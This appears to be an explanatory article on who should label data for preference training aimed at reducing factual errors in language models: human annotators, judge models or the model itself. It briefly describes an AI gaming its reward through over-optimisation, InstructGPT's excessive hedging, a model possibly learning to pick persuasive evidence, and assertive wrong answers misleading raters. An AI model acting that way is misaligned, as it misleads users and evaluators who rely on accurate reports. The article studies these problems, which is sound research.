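# Who should label the data when language models are trained to make fewer factual errors: people, other models or the model itself

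## Background: preference training and factual errors

Preference training adjusts a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one piece of a word after another, to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. It uses preference labels, which are judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The preferred answer and the rejected one form a preference pair. Developers have used this method to turn raw language models into engaging chat assistants. Researchers have since used it for the narrower aim of getting models to state fewer falsehoods, which requires labels that favour the more truthful answer. Those labels could come from people, a separate model or the model being trained.

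Truth needs separate attention because pre-training does not aim at it. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the words that came next. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is right almost every time, but it scores very badly whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, scores better because it gives some probability to whatever the text contains. When asked the question, however, this second model will sometimes name the wrong place.

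### From two answers to a trained model

In preference training, a developer gives the model a prompt and draws two or more answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A feedback source, the person or system that produces the labels, marks one answer in each pair as better. The developer then trains the model on the pairs. Tian and colleagues drew ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and paired each biography with every other one of the same person. This gave 45 pairs per person and at most 13,320 in total, minus ties. A parallel set of 900 medical questions with six answers each gave up to 13,500 pairs. Because answers are easy to generate, even a fairly short list of prompts can require many labels.

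To learn from labels, most methods borrow a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (w for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for loser). The left-hand side is the probability that the feedback source prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward $r(x, y)$ is a hidden number that measures how good the source finds answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is two points higher, 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

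Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model on the pairs without ever computing $r$ separately. It lowers this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where

$$s(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

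Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the answer's probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The score $s(x, y)$ compares the two probabilities and is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A larger value of the positive number $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, because a smaller shift in probabilities is then enough to bring the loss down.

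At the start the two models are identical, so every $s$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the expression inside the sigmoid is about 0.14 and the loss has dropped to about 0.63. The loss has the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, and the effect weakens as the gap between the two $s$ values grows. The loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with $s$ in place of $r$, so the model's own change in probabilities serves as the reward.

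Reinforcement learning takes a longer route. The developer usually fits a reward model first, a model that learns from the labels to predict which answers the feedback source would prefer. The model in training then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores each one, and training raises the following average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) - s(x, y)\big]$$

The average is now over a set of prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the model writes to them as it changes during training. The second term, the same $s$ as in DPO, penalises the model for drifting from the reference model. This limits over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward by exploiting errors in it. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, when the reward comes from preference pairs, minimising the DPO loss leads to the same best model as this objective. In practice, DPO needs a fixed set of labels, which people can produce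 at their own pace, while reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer as it appears. The developer must therefore have either a reward model or an automatic checker that computes the reward directly.

Nothing in these formulas refers to truth. The reward stands for whatever the feedback source happens to favour.

### Claims, factual errors and two lives of Marie Curie

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. A factual error is a statement about the world that is false, whatever its tone or usefulness. Once someone has split an answer into claims and checked them, the share that is true gives a simple measure of the answer's accuracy. Two invented replies to a request for a short biography of the physicist and chemist Marie Curie show how it works. Answer A is assured:

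> Marie Curie, without question one of the greatest scientists in history, was born in Kraków in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, went on to win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Medicine, and discovered polonium and radium.

Answer B is plain:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes. She discovered polonium. She died in 1935.

| Answer | Claim | True or false |
|---|---|---|
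| A | Born in 1867 | True |
| A | Born in Kraków | False (Warsaw) |
| A | Shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | True |
| A | Won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Medicine | False (Chemistry) |
| A | Discovered polonium and radium | True |
| B | Born in Warsaw | True |
| B | Won two Nobel Prizes | True |
| B | Discovered polonium | True |
| B | Died in 1935 | False (1934) |

The compliment that opens A is an opinion and does not count. A has three correct claims out of five, or 60%, and B three out of four, or 75%. (The discovery of the two elements counts as one claim here. A finer division would give A four out of six, which still leaves B ahead.)

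B should get the label if the measure is the share of true claims. It also has fewer errors, one against two, but both answers have the same number of correct claims. The share of true claims favours short answers. A biography that consisted only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 100%. Tian and colleagues used this share to label answers, but they counted correct and incorrect statements separately when they tested the trained models, so that a model could not look better merely by writing less.

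### What an ordinary preference label measures

Most preference labels come from a looser judgment of which of two answers is better, not from any such count. A reader who knows little about Curie could easily pick A, because it sounds confident and gives dates for its prizes, while the error about Kraków is hard to spot without a reference book. B is 15 percentage points more accurate, but if the reader values A's tone and detail more than that, A gets the label, and nobody can tell why from the label alone. DPO then makes the whole text of A, including the claim about a prize in medicine, more likely relative to the whole text of B.

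The harm done by raters' preference for assured answers depends on whether, across thousands of pairs, those answers are false more often than plain ones. If they are not, the preference is noise with respect to truth, and the model could still learn accuracy from enough labels, though it would also become more assured. The harm is greater if the qualities raters like bring errors with them. Specific detail is a likely case, since each added date or name is one more thing to get wrong. Readers can't rely on tone to spot these errors either. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* warns that ChatGPT "might sound confident—even when it's wrong".

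In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with a new model, OpenAI warns that length can raise scores on HealthBench without making answers more useful. The test scores medical answers against lists of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, wrote answers about 45% shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its raw score was lower, 47.1 against 55.6, but the adjustment narrowed the gap to 53.2 against 57.0. Some of the remaining gap may be real, since short answers leave out useful information, and OpenAI adds that answers this short fall below the range on which it calibrated the adjustment. If length can distort scores based on written criteria, it can presumably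 distort a simple choice between two answers at least as much.

Tian and colleagues directly compared ordinary preference labels with labels about facts. Meta had trained Llama-2-chat with ordinary human preference labels. Tian and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model of the same size, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, on automatically produced labels that recorded only which answer had the better factual score. On people and medical conditions outside the training set, their model's rate of factual errors was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because their model was trained on exactly these kinds of question while Llama-2-chat was trained for general use. Still, it is fair evidence that ordinary labels leave many avoidable errors in place. It does not show whether ordinary labels also add new errors.

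### How often current models get facts wrong

Published error rates run from about one claim in a hundred to well over half, depending on the questions and on what counts as an error. OpenAI's GPT-5 models of 2025 had an error rate of around 1% in long answers on well-documented topics, even without web access. Rates are higher in ordinary use. In ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on, 4.5% of claims were wrong for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The share of answers with at least one major error was 4.8% and 20.6% respectively. The average GPT-5 answer contained 7.2 correct claims, so a 4.5% error rate means roughly one wrong claim for every three answers, and most of these errors are presumably minor.

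OpenAI reports a different test in its 2026 system cards. The company collects conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer instead. It then measures how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat the flagged one, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. The smaller GPT-6 models improved on their predecessors in the same way. OpenAI reports the test again in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a secondary source, cites an OpenAI figure of 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged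 conversations.

These tests work well for comparing successive models but poorly for estimating how often users will encounter errors. OpenAI cautions that the conversations are especially error-prone and that error rates should be far higher than in normal use. A conversation also enters the collection only if a user noticed the mistake, so an error like Answer A's Kraków, which most readers would miss, is less likely to be included. Outsiders also have trouble checking such results. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that an OpenAI system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" for an internal hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items.

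The high figures come from *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, or standard set of test questions, designed to be difficult. It has 950 opening questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more in the same conversation. Outside programming, the model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up the source and reads it. The lowest average error rate was 30.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Without search, the lowest was 53.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. Both companies have since released newer models.

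A claim fails in this benchmark if the cited source does not exist or does not support it. A true statement with a bad citation therefore counts against the model, even though it is not a factual error in the sense above. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 with search gave a faulty reference for only 7.0% of claims, but for 29.5% the source did not support the content. The judge is also imperfect, and its verdicts on whether a source supports a claim matched those of two human annotators in 87.9% of cases. Even with a generous allowance for these limitations, specialised questions clearly produce far more errors than everyday ones.

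### The feedback sources and what divides their advocates

A developer who uses preference training to lower these rates can get labels from human annotators, a separate model or the model in training. Human annotators judge from what they know or can look up. A separate model can label answers from its own knowledge, as a judge model, or it can be part of a claim checker, a system that splits an answer into claims and tests each one against documents or search results. The model in training can provide a self-confidence score, which measures the model's confidence in a claim. One way to obtain this score is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Labels from any of these sources may apply to whole answers or to single sentences, spans or claims. Sentence-level feedback on Answer A would mark Kraków and the prize in medicine as wrong and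 leave the rest unmarked.

Advocates of the different sources disagree about how often the labels are right. A tired annotator might well miss that "died in 1935" is a year off, and so might a model that has learned the same wrong date. Advocates also disagree about cost, where the relevant figure is the price per correct label, since cheap labels that are often wrong may not save money.

The third dispute is over what a label should record. Suppose the model had no firm information about the year Curie died and guessed 1935. A label that records whether the claim is true would mark it as false. If the model had guessed 1934, the same kind of label would have marked the claim as true, and training would have encouraged guessing. A label that records whether the model had firm information would treat both guesses alike and favour leaving the date out.

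The last dispute is about whether a source's labels stay reliable as training changes the model's answers. A source that labels a few thousand ordinary answers sensibly may do much worse once training has pushed the model towards whatever that source overrates. Human annotators might overrate a confident manner, and a checker that rewards the share of true claims might overrate a very short answer, such as a one-sentence biography of Marie Curie.

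## The case for human annotators

People act on a language model's answers, so human annotators can judge them much as other readers will. They can tell a harmless error from a dangerous one and object to an answer that misleads without stating anything plainly false. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from the guidelines they wrote for OpenAI's annotators. If a user asks why a politician went to jail when the politician never did, the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear."

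People also make different errors from the model. A model that has learned the wrong year for Marie Curie's death will probably write that year and then approve it when a developer asks it to check. An annotator may know nothing about Curie, but has no particular reason to believe the same wrong year. People can also consult sources that the model lacks, such as a book nobody has scanned, a colleague, or their own experience as nurses. A claim checker with a search engine has some of this advantage, but only for what is online.

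For factual errors, the best of these arguments is probably that people's mistakes are independent. Who the annotators are matters a great deal when the labels record taste or values, but the correct label for a claim such as "Curie was born in Warsaw" is the same for every annotator.

### How people make the labels

Ouyang and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they chose annotators for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that follows instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the topics on which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for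 the written replies. The test did not directly measure whether candidates could find factual errors.

The contractors then received training, written instructions and access to a chat room where researchers answered their questions. For each prompt, they saw four to nine answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as made-up content, and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. Ranking is an efficient way to collect preference pairs, since four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Only the rankings were used to train the reward model, so ticking the box for made-up content affected training only if it also changed the ranking.

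Two contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Agreement is not label accuracy, but a simple model connects them. Suppose that every pair has one right label and that each annotator finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

This gives $p \approx 0.84$. The majority of three such annotators would be right with probability

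$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.93$$

That is the attraction of having several raters per item. OpenAI used only one contractor per comparison in most cases because of cost.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Many pairs have no single right label, because annotators weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Annotation errors explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Annotators also don't always err independently. A survey of feedback methods, *Bridging the Gap* (2023), warns that annotators who agree may all be wrong, because they share biases or read a vague instruction the same way.

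It is hard to know how much practice has changed because, as Xu and colleagues note, developers of major models have disclosed almost nothing about their annotators since 2022. Journalists have revealed a few details. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models.

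### InstructGPT and made-up content

OpenAI used human work in both stages of training InstructGPT. It first used supervised training to teach GPT-3 to imitate example answers, most of them written by contractors. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score from a reward model fitted to the contractors' rankings of answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. Many readers have taken this as evidence that human preference labels reduce invention.

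The comparison skips the model that had been through supervised training alone. Its result appears in a chart in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of January 2022:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised training alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

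The announcement gives InstructGPT's rate of made-up content as 17.2% and the paper gives it as 21%. Either way, the rate after preference training was more than double the rate after supervised training. Preference training did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into repeating popular misconceptions. It nearly doubled the score, while supervised training did not improve it. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement over GPT-3 in human evaluations as small but significant. The first test counts any detail that a summary adds as made up, even if it happens to be true, while TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true of the world.

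The instructions to annotators are a likely explanation for the rise in made-up content. When the contractors ranked answers for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about". An annotator who follows the first rule will often prefer a fuller summary with one invented detail to a thin one with none. The supervised model may also have written shorter answers, which leave less room for invention. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it did so in a separate test of toxic language, but they don't report answer lengths for these tasks.

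So the result counts more against the question annotators were asked than against using annotators. The rate fell to 7.8% largely because of people's example answers, and rose again when the model was trained on rankings by people told to put helpfulness first. Rankings that put truth first might have done better, but Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on them.

OpenAI told the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the model came to hedge too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused this. If they are right, written guidelines can make a model sound less certain as well as more certain.

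### Users as annotators

Labels can come from users as well as hired annotators. A user who replies "No, she was born in Warsaw" has marked an answer as wrong at no charge. If the model then writes a corrected version, the two answers form a preference pair.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such remarks contain anything a model could not find by itself. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic. Another model then made four damaged versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, for a total of 2,000. In one version, it replaced a name with a related but wrong one, much as Answer A has Kraków for Warsaw. In another, it deleted a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from erasing every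 user. A model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with a remark about the error and once without. The researchers repeated this on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained. A judge model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.

| Problem and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error, large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
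| Planted error, small model (Qwen3-8B) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint, small model | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every row. The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a stronger judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. For real complaints, the judge chose the successful revision in only 34% of cases when the large model had written both, and in 54% when the small model had. The remaining cases include ties. For planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%. A developer who relied on this judge for labels would have discarded most of the large model's successful revisions for real complaints.

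The study also had the large model judge pairs of revisions by the small model, where only one revision in each pair had removed the planted error. The large model chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to do so. Errors that a model cannot fix unaided are therefore also harder for it to recognise in another model's work. This supports the argument from independence, because an outside source of labels is most useful for these errors.

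The title of the study is nevertheless too strong. The large model fixed 70% of the real problems without feedback, so it could evidently detect most of them. For the planted errors, the "user" was the same model that had planted them, so those results measure how much it helps to be told about an error, not how well people find one. The real complaints came from people, but for these the automatic check for a successful fix agreed poorly with human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revisions and did not train a model on the feedback.

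Developers would have to filter such remarks before using them. A model that screened the real complaints classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were closer to personal taste, such as when a user gets a pasta recipe and then asks for a vegan version. Like OpenAI's flagged conversations, these remarks cover only the errors that users notice.

### How an assertive tone hides errors

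Hired annotators miss errors too, and a confident tone in the answer makes them miss more. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone with an instruction that the raters never saw. One version told the model to sound cautious and unsure, and another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable". Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

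| Tone requested | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did | Raters' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

These figures exclude the model's refusals. As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the raters found fewer. This is the bad case for preference training, where the answers raters like are also more often false.

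The raters' failure to notice errors is the more secure of these findings. The researchers' 300 answers covered five instructions, with about 60 answers for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, but a few disputed answers could not explain the raters' results. The raters marked errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive answers and at more than half of it in cautious ones.

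Overall quality scores were no better at measuring factual accuracy. In another experiment, one group of raters scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards, while another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Some answers were written for a different prompt. Raters marked these as less factual too, although being off topic does not make a statement false. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence how they judged the facts. In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

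Answers A and B illustrate how this could affect a label. A is assertive and has two errors, while B is plain and has one. Suppose, as a rough reading of the table, that a rater has a 9% chance of noticing any error in A and a 21% chance of noticing the one in B. The rater then faults only A in about 7% of cases and only B in about 19%. When a noticed error decides the label, the less accurate answer therefore wins almost three times as often as the more accurate one. In 72% of cases the rater notices no error in either answer and chooses on other grounds, such as detail and tone, which also favour A. These estimates assume that the results for how-to guides also hold for biographies and that raters never mark a true statement as false, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

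The raters had little time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings came to over £13 an hour, which implies that raters typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Few people could look up every date and name at that speed. The study is good evidence about quick judgements by crowd workers, but weaker evidence about skilled researchers who have several hours.

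### When annotators use AI

The argument from independence fails if the annotator asks a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. All three said that reviewers must not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor had used AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

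Cox gives no rate, only one contractor's remark that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". For a related task, summarising research abstracts, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model. Writing a summary is more tedious than choosing between two answers, so the rate for preference labels could well be lower. But models have since become far better and easier to access, which would raise it.

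It is hard to detect contractors who use AI to do their labeling. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not trust AI-detection software and should look at the overall pattern of a contractor's work. Signs of AI use include repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so a contractor who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice leaves no writing to inspect. The developer then pays a human wage for a label that a model produced.

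Some labels are bad even when the annotator doesn't use AI. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices mostly dilute the other labels, but deliberately bad ones push training in the wrong direction. Duplicate items and items with a known answer would expose a contractor who did either regularly. Hosking and colleagues used a check of this kind, and their raters scored the planted off-topic answer lower more than 97% of the time. This kind of check shows that a rater has read the answers, but not that they have looked anything up.

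### Evidence, narrower questions and experts

A better-designed task could remove much of the problem with tone. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations while it composed an answer. Raters compared two answers with the quotations in front of them, which made accuracy easier to judge. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) quoted its sources word for word to support its answers, and raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quoted passage supported it. If Answer A gives Curie's birthplace as Kraków and the passage beside it reads "born in Warsaw", a rater can reject the answer without knowing about Curie or looking her up, however confident the answer sounds.

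This design moves some of the risk of error to the quotation. The source may be wrong, and GopherCite's developers warned that a supported claim can still be false. The model also chooses what the rater sees, so it could learn during training to pick persuasive passages. A developer can reduce that danger by having someone else find the evidence, but each label then takes more work.

Narrower questions help for a similar reason, if they are narrow enough. Hosking and colleagues asked raters about factual errors instead of "Which answer is better?", and tone still swayed them. A question like "Was Marie Curie born in Kraków?" presents only the claim, without the answer's confident wording. It also leaves little room for the differences of taste that Xu and colleagues describe. Annotators who mark single spans of an answer work in much the same way.

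Hosking and colleagues suggest using several raters per item, though they did not test whether it would help. A simple majority vote may do harm. If each of three raters has a one-in-five chance of noticing the Kraków error, at least one will notice it 49% of the time. A majority will notice it only 10% of the time, because a lone rater who looked it up is outvoted by the two who did not. A sensible rule would let one rater's objection stand if it comes with a source, and use voting only for matters of taste.

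The remaining proposal is to use better raters. Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool with training and incentives, but they did not test this either. Specialised subjects need such raters because general annotators often cannot judge them at all. OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT contractors to skip prompts for which they lacked the expertise, which is honest but leaves the hardest questions with the fewest labels. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check 110 of the repairs to planted errors, the annotators set 16 aside as unfamiliar. A physicist would have caught both errors in Answer A, or at least known where to look. An AI assistant that points out suspicious claims could help a less expert rater do the same, though the rater would then depend partly on a model again. Expertise does not guarantee effort, however. Mercor used the term "our experts" in its statement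 to Cox about contractors who let AI do their work.

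## The case for a separate model as judge or fact-checker

A developer can also use a separate model instead of contractors to label the data. The model applies the same instructions to the ten-thousandth pair of answers as to the first, and its training text covers more physicists, medicines and court cases than any annotator could read about. It is also fast enough to score new answers during reinforcement learning, where human annotators would delay every step.

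The separate model can be a judge, which labels answers from memory, or part of a claim checker, which looks up each claim. The judge is simpler to run, but its factual labels are only as reliable as its memory.

### How a judge model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail, with PaLM 2, a Google language model, as the judge. The prompt opens with instructions, may include a few worked examples, and then gives the text and two answers, numbered 1 and 2. It ends with "Preferred Response=", so the next thing the model writes should be a number. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. This gives a soft label, such as 0.7 to 0.3, which carries more information than a bare choice. For summaries, the labels matched human ones slightly more often if the judge first wrote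 out its reasons.

Judges also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two answers and asked again, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the first answer and the smallest nearly always favoured the second. The researchers therefore showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives Answer A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, which is close to a tie, although the first order alone would have made A the clear winner.

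### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues then trained two versions of a small PaLM 2 model, one using a reward model fitted to human labels and the other using a reward model fitted to labels by the largest PaLM 2. People compared the two versions with each other and with a model that had only been through supervised training. The percentages in brackets are adjusted for length, because both kinds of preference training made the answers longer and raters tend to like longer answers.

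| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to supervised training alone | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human feedback preferred to supervised training alone | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Training with AI feedback and training with human feedback gave statistically indistinguishable results on both tasks. On a third task, avoiding harmful answers, AI feedback did better. Raters judged 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after supervised training alone. This is good evidence that a judge model can replace people as a source of ordinary preference labels.

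The study by Lee and colleagues is much weaker evidence about factual errors. They read some of the summaries and noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details when the model trained on AI labels did not. In one case it gave the author's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. In a follow-up blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, however, they found no significant difference between the models. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI labels reduce invention. It also tested whether summaries were faithful to a post that the judge could read, not whether they were true about the world.

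The gains probably had little to do with the judge's knowledge. When the judge was no larger than the model in training, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time. A judge of that size is unlikely to know many facts that the trained model does not, but it can still recognise a clear, complete summary. It was prompted to weigh coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality together, so its labels mix accuracy with other qualities, much as ordinary human labels do.

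### Better labels or better answers?

A strong model could write the answers instead of choosing between a weaker model's attempts. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this alternative. Many open models of the time first learned to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step looked very effective in these experiments, often raising the share of answers preferred to those of an older model by more than ten percentage points, but it was also the first time the model had received any help from GPT-4.

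Sharma and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and had GPT-4 write the example answers as well. Supervised training on these answers alone matched or beat the two-step method for every base model they tried. Adding GPT-4's preference labels brought little or no further improvement. They found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4. These results came even though the comparison favoured AI feedback, since the model that supplied the labels also graded the results.

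They explain that a labeler can only choose among answers that already exist. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, they placed the weak model's typical answer around the 40th percentile of quality and the strong model's around the 80th. Preference training improved the weak model, but imitating the strong one improved it more. The same limit applies to facts. If none of a model's sampled biographies places Curie's birth in Warsaw, preference labels on those biographies can't teach it the city.

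Sharma and colleagues measured how well models follow instructions, not how often they state falsehoods, and they call their claim limited. When the goal is fewer factual errors, imitating a stronger model has a drawback, because its answers contain facts the weaker model never learned. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, cite research suggesting that supervised training on new knowledge may encourage models to make things up. But InstructGPT had its lowest rate of made-up content after supervised training alone. A developer should therefore also try training on the judge's own answers before crediting AI labels with a drop in factual errors.

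### Mistakes that the judge shares

A judge model is more likely than a human annotator to share the trained model's mistakes, because developers train their models on much the same text. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Math and Code* that this makes the judge's labels circular. If a fact was rare in both models' training data, the judge uses its own uncertain knowledge to validate the other model's. They offer this as a hypothesis, but an earlier experiment supports it.

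Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first needed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. Raw agreement will not do, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, the average probability that the two models choose the same option in a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 60% of ten-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right 36% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option about 2% of the time, so they would agree on about 38% of questions. If they actually agree on 69%, $\kappa_p$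 is about 0.5. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means that the models' mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and one means complete agreement.

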